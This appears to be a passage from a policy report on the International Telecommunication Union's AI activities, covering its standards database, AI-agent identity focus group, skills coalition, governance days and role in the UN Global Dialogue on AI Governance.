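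The database links to the publications, some of which readers have to buy. This makes it easier to find out what exists before starting something new, but it does not stop two bodies from writing competing standards. It resembles the AI Standards Hub's *Standards Database*, which already covered more than 500 standards in 2025, but the Hub became a partner in ITU's version. ITU planned a committee of the contributing bodies to oversee the content. The committee could become more useful than the database itself if its members also used it to divide up new work.

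ITU, ISO and IEC also hold an International AI Standards Summit, first in New Delhi in 2024 and then in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) projected more than 300 participants from 65 countries for Seoul, and ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) recorded about 270 from 49. In the Seoul Statement, the three organisations committed to consider social as well as technical questions in standards, deepen understanding of how standards affect human rights, strengthen an inclusive community of people who write and use standards, and work with companies on training. The statement sets no deadlines and includes no way to check progress. Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) reports that the audience attended by personal invitation, a practice in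 some tension with the commitment to inclusion.

### Identities for AI agents

On 9 July 2026, during that year's AI for Good summit, ITU announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. An AI agent is software that plans and carries out tasks on someone's behalf, often by using other programs. If an agent logs in to a bank with its owner's password to pay an invoice, the bank can't tell the agent from the owner, or from a thief who has the password. With a verifiable identity, such as a certificate signed by an organisation the bank trusts, the bank could check which agent was making the request, whom it acted for and how much that person had allowed it to spend. The issuer could also revoke the certificate if the agent misbehaved.

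According to the group's ITU terms of reference, existing identity systems mostly suit human users and fixed services, and do not fully cover an agent that receives authority from a person and may pass some of it to other agents. Since a correctly identified agent may still act badly, the group is also to study how a bank or hospital could keep reassessing an agent's behaviour and stop trusting it. It may also examine whether X.509 can be adapted to agents. AI governance and the protocols that agents use are outside the group's scope.

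The group is open to any interested expert, but people from technology companies lead it. Its co-chairs are Debora Comparin of Thales, a French defence and technology company, and Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant, who also sits on the summit's Brain Trust. A Huawei employee was listed as vice-chair in June. ITU scheduled the first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and the second for Geneva in January 2027 (ITU, 2026).

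The Next Web's *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) called a focus group "a slow instrument" and warned that companies would set their own de facto standards in the meantime. China has already issued national standards on how agents identify themselves. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17, said at the launch that his colleagues were moving quickly but "deliberately taking the time to get the foundations right".

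The history of X.509 only partly supports Taddei. It shows that a well-designed format can last for decades, but ITU first published X.509 in 1988, before the web existed, whereas agents are already in wide use. Bogdan-Martin told the summit that agent traffic had overtaken human activity on the internet.

### What "over 150 AI standards" means

In her 2025 keynote, Bogdan-Martin said that ITU had published over 150 AI-related standards and was developing more than 100 others, according to Digital Watch. She did not define "AI-related". In March 2026 ITU reported a total of over 470 to its Council, but that included unfinished work and "related publications" as well as published standards, so it does not show that the number of standards had tripled. In the same report, ITU attributed more than 150 AI-related Recommendations to its multimedia study group alone, so either that group wrote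 nearly all the standards in the 2025 figure or ITU counts in more than one way.

The Council report's examples of AI standards include an image-compression system based on machine learning, a method for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, and guidance on using machine learning to predict call quality. Most concern AI in networks and media rather than chatbot safety, and the security of AI agents is a newer addition.

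ITU gave no usage figures with either total, so it is not clear how many products follow these standards or how many governments have put them into law. In Resolution 101, members asked one another to promote adoption but did not ask the director to measure it. At the end of the 2024 assembly, Onoe said his priorities were "impactful standards" and the industry engagement that creates the impact. Relying on industry engagement is reasonable for network equipment, because operators buy from several suppliers and need the parts to work together. It is less convincing for AI security guidelines, which a developer can ignore without losing compatibility.

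### The AI Skills Coalition

ITU launched the AI Skills Coalition at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. Technology companies, UN agencies, charities and education providers contribute courses to a shared online catalogue, and ITU and its partners also teach in person. The courses range from basic AI literacy for schoolchildren to graduate-level material and training for diplomats.

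| Date | Partners | Courses or programmes | Languages | People "reached" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 25 | – | – | – |
| July 2025 | Over 50 | Over 70 | – | "Thousands" |
| Early 2026 | Over 70 | Over 180 | 13 | 20,000 |
| July 2026 | 70 | Over 200 | 13 | – |
| Undated (July 2026 or later) | 84 | 247 | Over 18 | Over 36 million during 2026 |

The target for 2025 was to train 10,000 people, with an emphasis on developing countries. ITU's *AI Skills Coalition* announced early in 2026 that the courses were "reaching 20,000 learners". ITU met the target if everyone it reached counts as trained, but it did not publish how many of them finished a course or passed a test. Many people who sign up for free online courses never finish them.

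On its website for the coalition, ITU claims that "AI Skills Coalition–linked activities" reached more than 36 million learners in 2026, about 1,800 times the earlier figure, though the catalogue has grown by only about a third. The new total must use a much looser definition of a learner reached, and probably includes people who used partners' own platforms. Coursera is one of the new partners, and the plan was to put AI for Good courses on its platform, with more than 160 million users.

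Some of ITU's smaller programmes offer better evidence of learning. The training centres of the ITU Academy, its teaching arm, expected their total of certified learners since 2023 to reach 5,000 in 2026, according to ITU's *BDT Communique DTC Workshop and ATC Meeting* (2026). Most were policymakers from developing countries. A certificate shows at least that someone completed a course. AI Academy Asia, a coalition partner, trained more than 2,100 teachers and students in a year, and they produced 241 final projects. ITU's course on AI governance began in October 2025 with participants from 33 countries. Officials in the course draft five-year plans that their governments could later adopt or reject.

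In mid-2025, Bogdan-Martin told coalition partners that the real measure of progress would be the number of lives and livelihoods transformed, ITU reported. But the coalition's headline figures since then have been the numbers of partners, courses and learners.

### Young people and the Baku resolution

ITU runs the Robotics for Good Youth Challenge, in which teams of school-age children build robots for tasks such as disaster response. Teams from Venezuela and Brazil won in 2025, and the 2026 theme was food security. Bogdan-Martin said in July 2026 that students in more than 50 countries had built robots since 2024, though ITU had earlier described the challenge as active in more than 70. ITU also has a $1 million project with Google and the musician will.i.am to teach AI and robotics in five African countries, where some children will use the internet for the first time.

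ITU's development sector adopted its own AI resolution at its 2025 conference in Baku. The *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Final Report* lists it as Resolution 91, on "Artificial intelligence technologies in telecommunication development". A resolution of this kind directs the sector's work but does not oblige any country to provide or take up training, although MEA Tech Watch called this one "binding".

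ITU is carrying out the resolution through Academy courses, AI tools that help governments plan where to build networks, and a chatbot that answers questions using ITU's material on infrastructure. Egypt, which proposed the resolution, also led the talks that made AI a core theme of the sector's study group on digital transformation, and an Egyptian will chair that group until 2029.

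## AI Governance Day and ITU's part in the UN's AI negotiations

ITU also brings governments together to discuss rules for AI, although its member states have given it little authority to do so. ITU began with debates at the 2023 summit and added a separate policy day in 2024. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which ITU now helps run.

### The ideas of 2023 and the inter-agency group

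At the July 2023 summit, participants proposed a registry of new or anticipated AI applications, a global observatory on AI and new international bodies. Others preferred to give more power to existing organisations with relevant expertise. Geneva-based diplomats wanted a governance framework or guidelines that could keep up with the technology, according to ITU's *Working together for a better AI future*. ITU did not choose between these ideas. Its next step was to find out what was feasible and what already existed, with help from the UN group on AI that it led with UNESCO, according to ITU's *Statement on the closing of the 2023 AI for Good Global Summit* (2023).

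This Inter-Agency Working Group on AI consists of UN organisations, not governments. It drew up ten ethical principles, which UN leaders endorsed in 2022, as Bogdan-Martin wrote in *For the responsible and inclusive development of AI now*. The principles cover the use of AI inside the UN and place no duties on governments or companies. The group later published a white paper on the UN's existing institutions and international norms that could apply to AI governance. Scholl (2024) writes in *Key findings on the state of global AI Governance* that the heads of the UN's agencies endorsed the paper as a contribution to governments' debates. Because UN institutions were surveying themselves, the paper was always more likely to favour using them than building new ones.

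### AI Governance Day, 29 May 2024

ITU held the first AI Governance Day the day before the 2024 summit. ITU (2024) expected ministers and regulators from more than 70 governments, nearly half of them from developing countries, as well as companies, researchers, civil society groups and UN agencies. In the morning, 200 senior figures discussed how AI governance was developing and how to put it into practice. The afternoon was open to the public and included sessions on AI safety, whether developers should release large language models openly or keep them proprietary, and using technical standards to carry out laws.

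ITU's *AI Governance Day* (2024), the report of the event, describes an "AI governance paradox" in which regulation lags behind technology, as people often complain, but the tools for monitoring and controlling AI systems also lag behind regulation. A law can require an AI system to be safe before anyone has a reliable test of whether it is. The report therefore discusses compute governance, which means regulating AI through the computing power developers use, because computing power is easier to measure than data or algorithms. Scholl, who chaired the summit's programme, added that most countries still had no AI legislation.

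The paradox is a real problem, and it also suits ITU, which mainly produces technical standards. The public debates seem to have settled less. According to Scholl, industry leaders weighed the innovation and transparency that open models bring against the governance risks, and he mentions no agreement.

### The 2025 edition

ITU renamed the event the AI Governance Dialogue and held it on 10 July 2025, during the summit. Its chairs were Majed Al Mesmar, who heads the telecoms regulator of the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. ITU held a two-hour lunch for 200 invited guests and posted recordings of the morning and afternoon sessions.

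According to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said attendance had grown from 1,500 to over 9,000 in a year and 76% of participants came from developing countries. He was probably comparing a single day in 2024 with the full week in 2025, because 1,500 is far below the attendance of the whole 2024 summit, while 9,000 is close to that of the whole 2025 summit.

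The co-chairs' summary, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), has ten points, which ITU calls the "Ten Pillars for AI Governance". The co-chairs ask for practical measures rather than declarations, a say for every country, transparency, training, attention to energy and water use, and rules that work together across borders. In the most specific point, they ask for risk assessments, accountability and governance of computing power for powerful models. They do not say who should do any of this or by when, and they present the conclusions as their own vision, not as an agreement between governments.

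### The Advisory Body and its seven recommendations

By then, a separate group had set the agenda for the UN as a whole. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for one year. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity.

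Their final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were parties to all of them and 118 countries to none. The members recommended:

- an international scientific panel on AI, to report on its capabilities, risks and uncertainties;
- a policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year;
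- an AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and standards, debate them and find gaps;
- a capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres offering training, computing power and data;
- a global fund for AI, for countries that cannot otherwise obtain these things;
- a global AI data framework, with common standards for the origin and use of training data;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

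The UN report *Governing AI for Humanity* did not recommend an international AI agency, but accepted that governments might need stronger institutions with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more acute.

The Advisory Body gave ITU supporting roles. It named ITU and UNESCO as examples of agencies that could help the scientific panel. It suggested holding the policy dialogue on the margins of existing meetings in New York and Geneva, and listed AI for Good and three other UN events as more specialised places for further debate. A footnote on which subjects each agency could speak about assigns standards and uses of AI for the SDGs to ITU, and ethics and governance capacity to UNESCO.

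The AI office was the proposal least favourable to any ambition ITU had to lead. Its staff would report to the Secretary-General "without being tied to one part" of the UN system, and ITU would be one of several agencies lending people to it. The UN Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) now does much of this coordination.

### What governments adopted

Later in September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They committed in it to creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and took up the idea of a standards exchange. ITU does not negotiate General Assembly texts. Its clearest contribution was the inter-agency white paper, but there is no good evidence of how much delegates used it.

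Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on how the panel and the Dialogue would work, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) excludes military AI and assigns the Dialogue seven subjects, including safety, capacity gaps, human rights, open models and the compatibility of different countries' rules. ITU contributed a venue and staff. Governments placed the first Dialogue next to the AI for Good summit and asked the Secretary-General to draw on the inter-agency group for support, "within existing resources".

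These negotiations left the scientific panel with fewer tasks than the Advisory Body had wanted. Its 40 experts serve for three years and must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs if they see a need. The Advisory Body had also proposed quarterly digests and urgent reports on new risks. CSIS reported that many Western governments wanted independent experts in charge, while many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape the panel. Under the compromise, the Secretary-General recommends members after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them.

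Governments also reduced the policy dialogue from two meetings a year to one, which lasts at most two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The Advisory Body had wanted governments to share information about AI incidents that overwhelmed their own agencies, but incidents are not among the Dialogue's seven subjects.

Resolution 79/325 does not include the standards exchange, but ITU, ISO and IEC had launched their database a month earlier. The database provides the register of standards that the Advisory Body wanted, but not the debate about them or the search for gaps. Agreed definitions would also help. The Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards from ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE together by June 2024, fewer than ITU alone claimed a year later.

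| Idea | ITU's role in the Advisory Body's proposal | ITU's role in resolution 79/325 | ITU's role in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | One of the agencies that could support it | Support through the inter-agency group; UN employees cannot be members | Helped to run the meeting where the panel presented its first report |
| Policy dialogue | AI for Good as one of four places for further debate | AI for Good summit as the setting for the 2026 session | Co-coordinator of the joint secretariat, with UNESCO |
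| Standards exchange | One of several standards bodies; no leader named | None | Launched the database with ISO and IEC |

ITU has gained most where governments left the details undecided. For example, it was ready to build the standards exchange, although it had no special claim to lead it.

### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

The Dialogue met at Palexpo in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states.

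Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* lists ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's executive office as the joint secretariat. In the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, both co-chairs and Guterres thank ITU and UNESCO for coordinating it. The secretariat's role is organisational, since the co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary. The President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs.

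The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa presented the scientific panel's first report. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the report attributes about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. The panel also found that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. ITU's report had described much the same gap in 2024. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

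The two days produced a co-chairs' summary with four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit. The third is that developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone.

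Guterres made more specific proposals, including a pledge by companies to test AI systems for child safety before children can use them. He promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a global fund for AI, and said more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a capacity-building network. The fund and the network both correspond to recommendations of the Advisory Body.

### The United States, China and developing countries

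The United States opposes the UN's AI negotiations but has taken some part in them. It let the 2025 resolution pass without a vote. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council, and the United States missed the launch of the Dialogue the next day. He repeated the point in February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI." Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that a State Department official took a slightly softer position in June. In July, the White House sent an adviser, Katie Strickland, to address the Dialogue in Geneva. Opposition to global standards threatens ITU more directly than opposition to a UN debate, because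 standards are the part of AI governance where ITU has the most to offer.

China supports a central role for the UN. At the Security Council in 2025, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for norms and standards based on international consensus and criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers", a reference to American export controls. In July 2026 the Chinese diplomat Jia Guide again asked for international standards and a stronger UN, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI for Good* (2026). But China is also building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish that same month. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Some participants in a Brookings discussion dismissed it as mostly for show, with no Western members and few African ones.

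Developing countries mainly want access and capacity. At the launch in 2025, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, asked for action on gaps in infrastructure and skills. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the 2026 Dialogue, while most other groups put safety first. The South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress.

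Governments also disagree over human rights, and the split is not simply between rich and poor countries. EJIL: Talk! found that neither the 2026 statement of the Group of 77 and China nor Japan's mentioned human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in international human rights law.

### Overlap between Geneva and New York

Critics of the UN's AI work can point to real duplication. In July 2026 governments could discuss AI governance at two events in the same building in the same week. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, spoke at the opening of the Dialogue and took questions at the AI for Good summit about how developing countries could gain real power over AI's rules. The conclusions also overlap. Most of ITU's ten points from 2025 reappear in general terms in the four areas of convergence, though these now treat computing power as something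 countries lack rather than something to govern.

According to IISD, the chair's summary of a 2025 WSIS meeting claimed "strong consensus" that existing forums, including AI for Good, were "indispensable" to carrying out the Global Digital Compact. ITU's side can cite this in response, but it is weak evidence because ITU hosted the meeting.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) makes a better case for a division of labour. It recommends holding the Dialogue alongside ITU's events, which saves money and supplies an audience of companies, while ODET leads the work and guards against undue corporate influence. Comments by Giulio Coppi of the digital-rights group Access Now in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) show why such safeguards are needed. Coppi said the Dialogue had raised the alarm about humanitarian risks, while the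 summit spent the week hearing what industry meant by "good".

Sharing a venue is therefore sensible, but ITU has little reason to keep producing its own general summaries of AI governance. The Dialogue has the General Assembly's mandate and hears from the scientific panel. ITU could use its policy day for subjects where it has technical knowledge, such as how to test AI systems or identify AI agents.

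### Summaries that bind nobody

A more serious objection is that none of these meetings obliges anyone to act. Global Partners Digital notes that the co-chairs' summary has less political weight because governments do not negotiate it. Before the Dialogue, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against "two days of scripted national statements" and proposed six outcomes over the first two sessions, including a global framework for evaluating the most advanced models. The four areas of convergence do not include such a framework. Chatham House adds that the process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China, which have most of the computing power.

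Lamanauskas largely accepted the point at the 2026 summit. According to Stokel-Walker, he said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. His colleague Bilel Jamoussi argued that technical standards were the most practical way for countries to cooperate. In March 2025, ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. But standards are voluntary too, and a Chinese state-backed institute leads the effort to build a testing system around this one.

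Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, offers a different defence. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke (2026) argues that the summaries matter because of what follows them. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could then give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, start work on a treaty or shut the process down.

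This defence works for the UN's Dialogue but not for ITU's own policy days, because their summaries had no such route into negotiations. In ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Bogdan-Martin could only offer the 2025 conclusions as input to the Global Dialogue.

The next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, alongside a UN forum on science and technology rather than an ITU event. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as the session's co-chairs. They will have to find common understandings among governments that disagree about whether global governance of AI should exist.
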